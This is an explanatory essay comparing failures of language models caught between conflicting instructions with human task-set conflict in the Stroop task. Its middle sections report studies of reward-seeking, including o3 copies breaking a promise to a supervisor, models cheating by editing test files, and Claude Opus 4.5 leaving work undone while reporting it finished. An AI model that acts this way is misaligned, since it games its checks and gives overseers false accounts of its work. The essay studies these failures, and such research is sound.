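# Whether interference between competing goals in language models resembles human task-set conflict

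## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. Developers turn these models into assistants that follow written instructions, but the assistants sometimes do the wrong thing even when they can do the right one. AI safety researchers often attribute such failures to training, which may have given the model an unintended goal. Another possible explanation comes from psychology. People also fail at tasks they understand and can perform, and psychologists have attributed some of those failures to a conflict between two tasks that are active at once.

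For example, a developer builds a product on a language model and writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. In it, the developer tells the model to answer only in valid JSON, a strict data format that other software can read. A user then asks a question and asks for the explanation in plain English. The model replies in prose, and the developer's software breaks because it requires JSON.

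Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, included this pair of instructions in a benchmark of 41 such conflicts. Inability probably doesn't explain the prose, because each of the eight models they tested complied more than 94 per cent of the time across the benchmark when given only one instruction from a pair. There is also little doubt about which answer was right. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's published rules for model behaviour, describes a chain of command in which the instruction with the higher authority takes precedence, and a developer outranks a user. *Control Illusion* (2025) had already reported that models handle even simple formatting conflicts like this one inconsistently.

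The *wrong-objective account* attributes the failure to what the model learned in training. Perhaps it learned to give the user whatever the user last asked for. In most training conversations, that aim and the intended one would lead to the same reply, so training would not have corrected it. OpenAI acknowledges that models can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. If this is what happened, the model produced the prose by competently pursuing the wrong objective.

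The *competition account* explains the reply by how the model selects an output at run time. The requests for JSON and for prose each activate a task representation in the model, both are active at the same time, and the one for prose ends up controlling the reply. The model may well have learned that the developer's instruction counts for more, but that was not enough in this case.

Training matters on either account, since everything a model can do at run time depends on it. The accounts differ on whether training gave the model a wrong aim, or several usable task representations and an unreliable way of choosing between them.

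This makes a practical difference. A wrong aim should affect behavior wherever it diverges from the instructions, including in situations nobody tested, and the natural remedy is to change the training. A failure of selection should come and go with whatever strengthens one task against the other, such as the wording of a request or its place in the prompt, and a developer might fix it without retraining. A capable system that steadily pursues the wrong aim is also a different hazard from one that does its job until an awkward prompt triggers the failure.

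Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied a neighbouring distinction. They put the same questions to the same model many times, usually at least thirty, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake each time, and variance is the scatter between attempts. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or acted. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

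Competition between tasks can produce bias as well as variance, so bias alone does not show that a model has the wrong objective. If the same task wins every time, the error is consistent and counts as bias. One of the models that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested followed the system instruction in only a tenth of conflicts, a pattern that either a wrong objective or competition could explain. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how a model comes to produce one reply rather than another.

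### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

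P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, because logarithms turn the product into a sum. They also give a graded measure of how close a rival answer came. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to an opening brace, which would begin a JSON object, and 0.6 to the word "The", which would begin a prose reply. The difference in log-probability is ln(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1. If the model replies in prose, the finished text shows only the prose, whereas the log-probabilities also show that JSON was possible and how much less likely it was.

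Probability can also affect tasks where it should be irrelevant. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but 17 per cent when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Failing at 29 was hardly a sign that the model could not count that far. Ku and colleagues connect such cases with an old distinction in cognitive science between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, the behaviour observed on a given occasion.

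The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and each error leads to a small change in the weights. The pretrained model does little except continue text. In Lambert's example, when asked for the capital of France, it might continue with a question about the capital of Germany. *Instruction tuning* continues the same kind of training on examples of requests with good replies, usually counting only errors in the reply. After instruction tuning, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

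*Reinforcement learning* works on whole replies. The model generates several replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the better ones more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements of which of two replies is better. Lambert calls such a score at best a proxy for what the designers want, and the difference between the two is one possible source of a wrong objective.

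Chat models receive their input as messages with roles. The system message holds the developer's instructions, the user message holds what the person typed, and the assistant's reply follows. In the standard arrangement that Lambert describes, software joins the messages into one sequence of tokens, with special marker tokens between them. Some models have no distinct system role. The format for Gemma-3-27B, one of the eight models in the benchmark, places the developer's text in the user's turn. Software can keep the messages in order, but the rule that the system message outranks the user message has to come largely from training.

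### Looking inside a model and changing what happens there

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the internal process for people without a technical background. The model converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of *layers* that refine it step by step. The vector at a given layer and token position is an *activation*. Within each layer, a component called *attention* lets a position draw on information from itself and earlier positions, but not later ones. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to calculate the probabilities.

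In the JSON example, the system message comes first and its positions cannot use information from later ones, so its activations are the same whatever the user types. Any conflict between the two requests therefore has to arise in the user's message or after it, where information from both is available.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. For the JSON example, a researcher could collect the activations at the last token of several thousand conflicting prompts, record which instruction the model then followed, and train the classifier to predict this. If it predicts accurately on new prompts, the activations contain information about the outcome before the model writes the first word of its reply.

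The model may not use that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, note that probing studies have built up a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from its presence. A probe may also be picking up something simpler than a conflict. If models nearly always follow requests for bullet points and seldom follow requests for JSON, a classifier that only recognises the type of request will predict quite well whether the model follows it.

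To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to intervene. *Steering* changes an activation during a run, most simply by adding a vector to it:

h → h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is a direction that the researcher associates with some behaviour, and α sets the strength of the steering. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) applied the method to format instructions, such as using JSON. For many of these instructions, steering raised compliance even when the prompt did not contain the instruction. But in one small model that already had a written instruction to use JSON, steering at later layers reduced both accuracy and text quality. Successful steering shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily controls the behaviour that way.

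*Activation patching* stays closer to how the model ordinarily works, because the inserted activation comes from a real run of the same model. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, at one layer and position, with the saved one. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was probably somewhere else. Researchers repeat the procedure over many layers and positions.

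The same procedure would work for the JSON example. In one prompt, the system and the user both ask for JSON. In the other, the system still asks for JSON but the user asks for prose. Copying an activation from the agreeing prompt into the conflicting one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the JSON output. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activation being replaced was necessary for that output.

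Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two tests can give quite different results. If a behaviour needs two components, restoring only one has no effect, while disrupting either one destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but disrupting one has no visible effect because the other still produces it. A researcher who ran only one of the tests could easily miss a task representation.

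The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. Patching locates the parts of a model that handle the *difference* between two prompts, but not the parts that handle what the prompts have in common. For example, patching between two English prompts will not show where the model represents that the text is English.

### The human tasks

The comparison with people rests mainly on two laboratory procedures. In the Stroop task, a person sees colour words in coloured ink and has to name the ink colour rather than read the word. People answer more slowly and make more mistakes when the word and the ink differ, such as "red" in blue ink, than when they match.

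In task switching, a person alternates between two simple tasks on the same material, such as judging whether a digit is odd or even and whether it is larger or smaller than five. People answer more slowly and less accurately just after the task changes than after it repeats, and psychologists call this difference a switch cost.

Psychologists have attributed both effects to competition between *task sets*, the mental settings that prepare a person for a particular task. Someone who says "red" when asked to name the blue ink of the word "red" can still repeat the instruction, and few people would conclude that they were secretly trying to read. The analogy is attractive because it might explain the JSON case in the same way, without a hidden goal, since the model can also do what the developer asked but does something else.

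### What "goal" and "resembles" mean

A goal here is whatever organises behaviour towards an outcome, so a model can have one without wanting anything. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) defends a similar usage with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, on which it is legitimate to describe a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps explain or predict its behaviour. This leaves open whether the system really has mental states.

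*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, calling a system goal-directed only reports how well a certain formal model fits it. The objection is more serious for the wrong-objective account, which can too easily become a redescription of the behaviour it is meant to explain. Anyone can see the prose reply and say the model had the goal of writing prose, but the claim is informative only when the supposed goal predicts behaviour in cases other than those that suggested it.

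"Resembles" can also mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that models and people show the *same pattern of errors*, meaning that they fail on the same kinds of trial and the same changes make the failures more or less frequent. Ku and colleagues give an example from another area. For any two events A and B, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must equal zero. When people estimate the four probabilities, the total deviates systematically from zero, and the total from GPT-4's estimates did so in a qualitatively similar way. This similarity does not establish whether the human and model errors have the same cause.

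A stronger claim is that models and people share a *functional organisation*. A model would then have separable representations of tasks, these would compete for control of the output, and something would settle the competition. The parts would have to play the same roles as in people, whatever they were made of. A still stronger claim is that the *same mechanism* is at work, so that the competition runs through the same kind of process step by step. Since a transformer has no biological neurons, this could only mean that the computations are alike.

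The distinctions draw partly on the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which Ku and colleagues apply to language models. Marr separated the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and their physical realisation. These levels match the three claims only loosely. Psychologists have long inferred mental procedures from errors and reaction times, and Ku and colleagues likewise treat error patterns as evidence about the middle level. A shared pattern of errors is therefore some evidence for a shared organisation, but it is weak evidence when a simpler cause, such as one answer being more common in text, would produce the same errors. Intervening on the activations is a more direct way to test for a shared organisation.

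## Failures explained by a wrong objective learned in training

The wrong-objective account claims that the model failed because the failure served an unintended aim. If so, the model would have acted differently if a different action had served that aim. Suppose the developer asks for JSON, the user asks for prose, and the model replies in prose. If it has learned to satisfy whatever the user last asked for, it should reply in JSON when the two requests are swapped. If it still writes prose, it probably just has a habit of writing prose.

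### Wrong signals and wrong generalisations

Strictly, only a training signal can be misspecified, because designers write the signal but not the objective a network learns from it. People sometimes call the learned objective in such failures "misspecified", but "unintended" is more accurate. A network can learn an unintended objective from either a faulty signal or a good one.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, from December 2016, contains a well-known example of a faulty reward signal. In a boat-racing game, the reward came from scoring points rather than finishing the race, and the boat ended up circling to collect points. It had learned what the signal rewarded, so the mistake was in the signal.

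Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward signal is correct. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and picks up a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave their agents a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. In testing, they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still navigated competently to the end of the level, but missed the coin.

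The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels, the failure became less common. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that even modest variety could be enough. An agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

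The two causes need different fixes. More training would only have made the boat better at circling, so the designers had to change the reward. In CoinRun, the reward could stay the same, but the levels needed more variety.

It is often hard to tell which cause led to a language model's failure. In the JSON case, both would produce the same reply. Human raters may have preferred friendly prose even when the system message ruled it out, which would be a misspecified signal. Or they may have scored every such conflict correctly but seen too few of them to correct the unintended aim, which would be goal misgeneralization.

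### Evidence for a wrong objective

CoinRun is persuasive partly because the agent still plays well when the coin is moved. If it had started falling into lava, the obvious conclusion would have been that it couldn't cope with unfamiliar levels. Evidence for a wrong objective therefore has to show first that the model is still competent. In the JSON case, the prose should answer the user's question well, and the model should be able to produce valid JSON when no other goal competes.

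Competence can also make an agent seem to have learned the right goal when it hasn't, since skills useful for one goal are often useful for another. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, considers whether a somewhat better score in the test levels means that an agent has learned the right goal. Plausibly it doesn't, because an agent that has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck will come across more coins whatever its goal.

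The errors should also serve one identifiable aim, which a researcher names before looking at new cases. Errors with no common aim count against the explanation that the model learned a wrong objective.

Finally, the aim should *persist across wordings and settings*, although persistence is weaker evidence when the settings all share a feature that could strengthen one task over another. For example, if the user's request always comes last, its position might explain the persistence.

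Trained agents may not have aims orderly enough to meet these conditions. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most were then trained with another object. Brown and Young then put the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first, over 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs.

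None of these agents had ever had to choose between two objects in training. Brown and Young nevertheless asked whether each agent's choices fitted a single scale of preference, on which every object has a score and

P(A rather than B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in each of the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

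The agents' preferences were fairly coherent but did not amount to a single goal. The scores reflected shapes and colours from both stages of training, and shape usually counted for more than colour. Agents still valued features of their first goal even when the second stage gave them no reason to. When the two goals shared a feature, its value grew, and the new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

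These were small image-processing networks in a toy world. But language models also go through several stages of training, and an aim learned in an early stage could plausibly persist through a later one in the same way. A developer who looked only at the last stage would then have trouble explaining the resulting failure.

### Reward-seeking

The best current evidence for a wrong objective in language models concerns the aim of scoring well. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this aim from *reward hacking*, which is taking unintended actions that earn high reward. A *reward-seeking* model works out what would earn reward and acts on that. The circling boat was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because the agent had no concept of a reward process. A model can also be reward-seeking without doing anything wrong. For example, it might notice that it could cheat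 on a programming test, but solve the problem properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating.

Ordinary testing will not reveal such a model as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, addressed this problem by changing what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, from a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite style. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed, then gave both copies programming tasks.

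The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option was better code. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed an AI model complying, so the models had no examples to imitate. The researchers included a second party because earlier trials with one party had gone wrong. In those trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

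Højmark and colleagues measured the result as a difference in log-odds:

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, other party opposes f) − logit R(grader opposes f, other party prefers f)

R is the proportion of replies with feature f, and logit R is ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model's replies favour the grader. The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. It mostly identified the party each model was trained to please, except that the user-pleasing model's replies slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

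They then tested copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on. The models' responses to conflicts among users, the leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the later copies had probably not just become more responsive to authority in general.

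Another experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. A late copy of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when, according to its documents, the grader rewarded task completion and the leadership wanted honesty. With the preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9 per cent of the time. For an early copy, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In log-odds, the difference between the two conditions is about 4.2 for the late copy and 0.7 for the early one.

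The late copy already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded task completion therefore changed little, and most of the effect came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. On the early copy, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty salient to the model whichever party favoured it, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either rate alone.

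This evidence meets the conditions for a wrong objective quite well, because the model does the task competently, the researchers named the aim beforehand, and changing what serves the aim changes the behaviour. Persistence is less certain, because the rise over training was clear on short Python problems and on the promise-breaking tasks but mixed on two other sets. The result also comes from unreleased copies of one model in a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

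In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the procedure to Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, but did not replicate the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. However, Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that their training recipe doesn't suit it, and they needed many attempts to get the recipe and their documents to work.

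They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the test files. The training documents never mentioned that trick. When the models chose between two ways of building a list, learning to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. At least in the OpenAI model, learning to cheat seems to have made behaviour follow what the grader rewards more broadly.

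If reward-seeking is common, the fix that worked for CoinRun may not work for language models. Varying the coin's position broke the link between the coin and the end of the level, but every training task has a grader, so varying the tasks doesn't break the link between doing well and pleasing the grader. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, even suggests that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, with enough diversity, reward-seeking becomes dominant even if its starting probability is very low.

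Most arguments about which traits training favours are still qualitative. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues propose a quantitative framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several models and training set-ups. The framework could help show which pressure produced a particular unintended aim, but researchers would still need to show that the aim caused a given failure.

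### Several motivations instead of one

Everyday experience with language models suggests that a single aim doesn't fully explain their behavior. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are no longer the company's latest models, on long and difficult tasks. Opus 4.5 regularly left parts of large tasks undone and reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially when the omission wasn't obvious right away. But when the researcher asked whether it had done everything in the instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not.

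The researcher calls this *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that the model tries to look as though it has done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. The researcher suggests that it comes from poor incentives in reinforcement learning, where graders of hard-to-check tasks reward work that looks complete. Such a reward signal would be misspecified. But the researcher doubts that a coherent goal explains most of the behaviour, and attributes much of it to "a kludge of motivations that perform well in training".

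This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because it reflects one person's use of the models, on tasks close to the limits of their ability. The researcher admits that in many examples it isn't clear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability. The researcher also estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that these particular behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar ones to persist on work that is very difficult to check.

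Other work from Redwood Research gives reasons to expect more coherence. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere, because training reinforces a pattern of thought in every situation where it is useful. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes present misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like the pursuit of good performance in training and evaluations. The two views may fit different stages of development, since a model could begin with many separate tricks and gradually come to rely on what they have in common.

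If the kludge view is right about current models, the wrong-objective account still holds in a weaker form. Training would have left the model with several unintended motivations, such as avoiding visible failure, finishing early and making the report sound complete, which often favour the same behaviour. These would still explain why the errors make the model's work look better than it is. They would be less useful for predicting what the model does in a new situation, where avoiding visible failure might favour carrying on and another motivation might favour stopping.

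Someone who holds the weaker form also has to explain which motivation prevails on a given occasion, so they need something like the competition account. The two accounts still differ in what competes. Nobody wanted the model to have the motivations in the kludge, whereas replying in JSON and replying in prose are both legitimate tasks. It is harder to say whether a learned tendency to favour one legitimate task over another is itself a wrong objective.

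### An aim confined to one context

A model might also pursue an unintended aim in only one kind of context. Højmark and colleagues allow for this by treating reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs. For example, a model could reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training, but in ordinary chat rely on rough ideas of what satisfies users. It is unclear whether such a model has a wrong objective, since most of the time it behaves as intended for acceptable reasons.

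Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built an extreme case by training a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on examples of two characters answering multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly if the question is labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses if it is labeled "Distribution: B". Bob does the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. After training, the model began its replies as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

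The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the names. The model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while its accuracy on label B fell from 0.40 to zero. A loss of ability can't explain the fall, because the model could still answer the same questions under label A.

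Barzdukas and colleagues describe the model as a mixture of policies, where a policy is a rule for responding to prompts:

π_w(y | x) = Σ w_i π_i(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and w_i is the weight on policy i. In the idealised version, reinforcement learning leaves the policies alone and changes only their weights. Each weight depends on an underlying score η_i, which changes at the rate

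dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the policy's average reward in training and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the best one eventually disappear. If several tie for the best, those that start with more weight grow faster.

The CoinRun levels created a tie of this kind. If the idealised model applies there, even a slight initial tendency to head for the end of the level would have grown during training, although the reward never favoured it over heading for the coin. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, likewise hold that the result of training depends partly on how likely each pattern of thought was at the start.

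Refusing to answer is hardly an aim, but Barzdukas and colleagues also ran a version in which the unhelpful character always gives the letter after the correct one. To do that reliably, the model has to work out the right answer first. Again, training on one label made performance on the other worse. The model remains competent, its errors follow a single rule, and the rule holds for new questions with the same label. The wrong-objective account fits such a model even though it behaves exactly as its designers wanted under the other label.

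The wrong-objective explanation fits less well before reinforcement learning, when the model sometimes answers as Alice and sometimes as Bob. No stable aim explains which of the two a particular reply will follow at that stage.

A model can learn a wrong objective that applies only in some contexts. But if those contexts can be arbitrarily narrow, a researcher can explain every failure by assigning each failed prompt its own objective. To avoid this, the researcher has to be able to describe the context without listing the failures, and the objective has to predict what the model does in new cases within that context. "The model puts the user first whenever the conflict is about format" meets both requirements if it correctly predicts how the model handles conflicts over bullet points, headings and length. "The model puts the user first when the developer wants JSON and the user wants plain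 English" only restates the failure it is meant to explain.

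## Task sets and the Stroop effect in people

The competition account can also just restate the failure, because any mistake can be attributed afterward to a competing task. Psychologists have faced this problem with the Stroop task. To show that whole tasks compete, they need to find effects that a conflict between two particular answers would not produce.

In 1995, the psychologists Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell described adopting a *task set* as choosing, linking and setting up the mental processes that a task needs. For naming ink colours, this might mean attending to the colour, finding its name and saying it aloud. In *Task Switching*, Gilbert and Shallice distinguish a task set from a single stimulus-response mapping, such as saying "red" on seeing the word "red". A task set contains all the mappings that a task requires, so the reading task set would prepare someone to read "table"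 as well as "red".

A word could interfere with colour naming in two ways. If "red" appears in blue ink, the word and the ink suggest different answers, which is *informational conflict*. The word may also activate the task of reading, which then competes with the task of colour naming. This *task conflict* should arise even when the word in blue ink is "blue" and both tasks lead to the same answer.

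Telling them apart requires several kinds of trial. On a *congruent* trial the word matches the ink, and on an *incongruent* trial it names a different colour. On a *neutral* trial the irrelevant feature suggests none of the possible answers. Some experiments use unrelated words such as "table" for this, and others use letter strings such as "xxxx". The choice matters because people can read "table" but not "xxxx".

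### A model with two pathways

Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland published an influential model of the Stroop effect in 1990. It is a small neural network with one pathway for words and another for colours, which meet at a shared set of response units. If the word "red" appears in blue ink, the model works as follows:

1. The input units for the word "red" and the colour blue become active.
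2. Each sends activation along its own pathway. The connections in the word pathway are stronger, because adults have had much more practice at reading words than at naming colours.
3. A task unit for colour naming, which represents the instruction, biases processing in favour of the colour pathway.
4. The colour activates the response "blue" and the word activates the response "red". The model responds when the evidence for one answer exceeds the evidence for the other by a set amount.

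The bias is strong enough to produce the answer "blue", but some activation still reaches "red", which slows the answer. Reading depends much less on its task unit, which explains why the ink colour hardly interferes when people read the word.

A simplified version, which leaves out most of the model's details, shows what this implies. Let c be the rate at which the ink adds evidence for the right answer, and let w be the smaller rate at which the word adds evidence for the colour it names. If the model responds once the difference reaches θ, the response times are:

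neutral = θ/c

congruent = θ/(c + w)

incongruent = θ/(c − w)

Interference (the delay on incongruent trials) and facilitation (the speed-up on congruent trials) both depend on w. If people focus better on the colour, w falls, and both effects should shrink.

Parris (2014), in *Task conflict in the Stroop task*, found that interference and facilitation can change in opposite directions. Thirty-five students named colours after either a long pause (3.5 seconds) or a short one (0.2 seconds) before each trial. With the long pause, interference was 45 milliseconds (ms) and facilitation was 8 ms. With the short pause, interference fell to 15 ms but facilitation rose to 46 ms. Parris proposed that the short pause kept people focused on colour naming and so reduced task conflict, which had been slowing both congruent and incongruent trials.

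The result is a problem for a model with a single source of interference and facilitation, but it is less clear that task conflict explains it. The neutral trials used real words, which should also cause task conflict, yet responses to them hardly changed. Parris suggests that colour words activate reading more strongly because they are also possible answers. Errors on incongruent trials rose from 3.2 to 6 per cent with the short pause, so people may also have been hurrying.

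### The evidence for task conflict

If interference depends on how strongly a word is linked to its pronunciation, words that are easier to read should interfere more. *Do Task Sets Compete in the Stroop Task and Other Selective Attention Paradigms?* (Parris, Hasshim and colleagues, 2023) describes how Monsell and colleagues tested this in 2001. People named the ink colours of common words, rare words and pronounceable nonwords. In a separate task, they took longer to read rare words and nonwords aloud than common words.

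How easily a word could be read made little difference to how much it slowed colour naming. Common words interfered no more than rare ones, and real words no more than nonwords. If anything, rare words caused slightly more delay. Monsell and colleagues concluded that anything sufficiently word-like activates the task of reading. On this view, "table" and a nonword such as "fanit" interfere about equally because both activate the reading task set, even though only "table" has a familiar pronunciation.

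People also name colours more slowly for neutral words than for letter strings. A neutral word such as "table" does not suggest a colour, so this delay is hard to explain as a conflict between two colour names. *The primed Stroop is not a Stroop task* (2026) notes that several studies have found the difference when people answer aloud. It is harder to find when people press buttons.

The most distinctive evidence of task conflict is *reverse facilitation*, in which people respond more slowly to congruent words than to letter strings. Congruent words usually speed people up because they match the right answer. Liat Goldfarb and Avishai Henik suspected that people normally control task conflict well enough to hide it. In 2007, they made three quarters of the trials letter strings, so that people seldom had to guard against reading. People then took about 130 ms longer to respond to congruent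 words than to letter strings. When people saw a cue indicating whether a word or a letter string was coming, their average response time for congruent words fell from 942 to 834 ms, and the reverse facilitation was no longer significant.

*Task Conflict and Task Control* (Littman, Keha and Kalanthroff, 2019) also reviews physiological evidence. The anterior cingulate cortex, a brain area that many researchers think monitors conflict, is more active for congruent words than for letter strings. People's pupils, which widen with mental effort, are wider for both congruent and incongruent words than for letter strings about 500 ms after the stimulus appears. They widen further for incongruent words at about 900 ms. This timing would make sense if the tasks begin to compete before the particular answers do.

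### How weak control lets both tasks become active

In the Cohen model, the instruction sets the task unit, and the word only affects the responses. Kalanthroff, Davelaar and colleagues (2017), in *Task Conflict and Proactive Control*, propose a model in which the word can also activate a task. Colour naming and reading each have a task unit, and the two units inhibit each other. The connections between the input and task units run both ways, so seeing a word activates the unit for reading.

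The result depends on *proactive control*, the preparation before the stimulus appears. In the model, this is an input to the colour-naming unit. If the input is strong, the colour-naming unit quickly suppresses the reading unit when the word appears. If it is weak, the word has time to activate the reading unit, and both units are active for a while.

Kalanthroff and colleagues calculate the task conflict from the product of the two activations:

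task conflict = k × (activation of colour naming) × (activation of reading)

Here k is a constant. If we ignore it, activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.09, while two activations of 0.5 give 0.25. The total activation is the same in both cases, but the conflict is much greater when neither task dominates.

Task conflict then inhibits all the response units. Kalanthroff and colleagues compare this to braking when it is unclear which task to do. The inhibition slows the answer to "blue" in blue ink even though the word and the ink agree. A letter string does not activate the reading unit, so it causes no delay. In their simulations, a proactive input of 0.15 produced ordinary facilitation, and 0.025 produced reverse facilitation. Colour naming still won over reading with the weaker input, but it took longer.

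The model could explain why reverse facilitation appears in such different circumstances, because in each one people plausibly have less control over which task they are doing. Researchers have found it when people alternate between reading and colour naming with no time to prepare, when they have to keep updating a list in memory while doing the Stroop task, and when they respond despite a signal to stop. Children aged five and six also showed it in a version of the task with numbers, without any special manipulation.

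The newer model also addresses an old problem with the Cohen model. People's response times vary more for congruent words than for letter strings, but the Cohen model produced the opposite. In the newer model, random variation in the competition between tasks affects only trials with words, which makes response times on those trials more variable.

### A worked example

The reaction times in this table are invented to show how researchers could separate the two kinds of conflict when the ink is always blue.

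| Stimulus | Condition | Strong proactive control | Weak proactive control |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| xxxx | Letter string | 700 ms | 700 ms |
| table | Neutral word | 710 ms | 740 ms |
| blue | Congruent word | 690 ms | 720 ms |
| red | Incongruent word | 800 ms | 830 ms |

With weak control, the calculations are:

- Task conflict: neutral word − letter string = 740 − 700 = 40 ms
- Informational conflict: incongruent word − neutral word = 830 − 740 = 90 ms
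- Help from a matching word: neutral word − congruent word = 740 − 720 = 20 ms
- Reverse facilitation: congruent word − letter string = 720 − 700 = 20 ms

The reverse facilitation is smaller than the task conflict because the matching word offsets half of the delay. With strong control, task conflict slows responses by only 10 ms and the matching word still speeds them up by 20 ms, so people respond to "blue" 10 ms faster than to "xxxx". That comparison no longer shows the remaining task conflict.

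An experiment with only congruent and incongruent trials would not reveal this change. The difference in response time between the two trial types is 110 ms in both columns, although task conflict is four times as large in one column as in the other.

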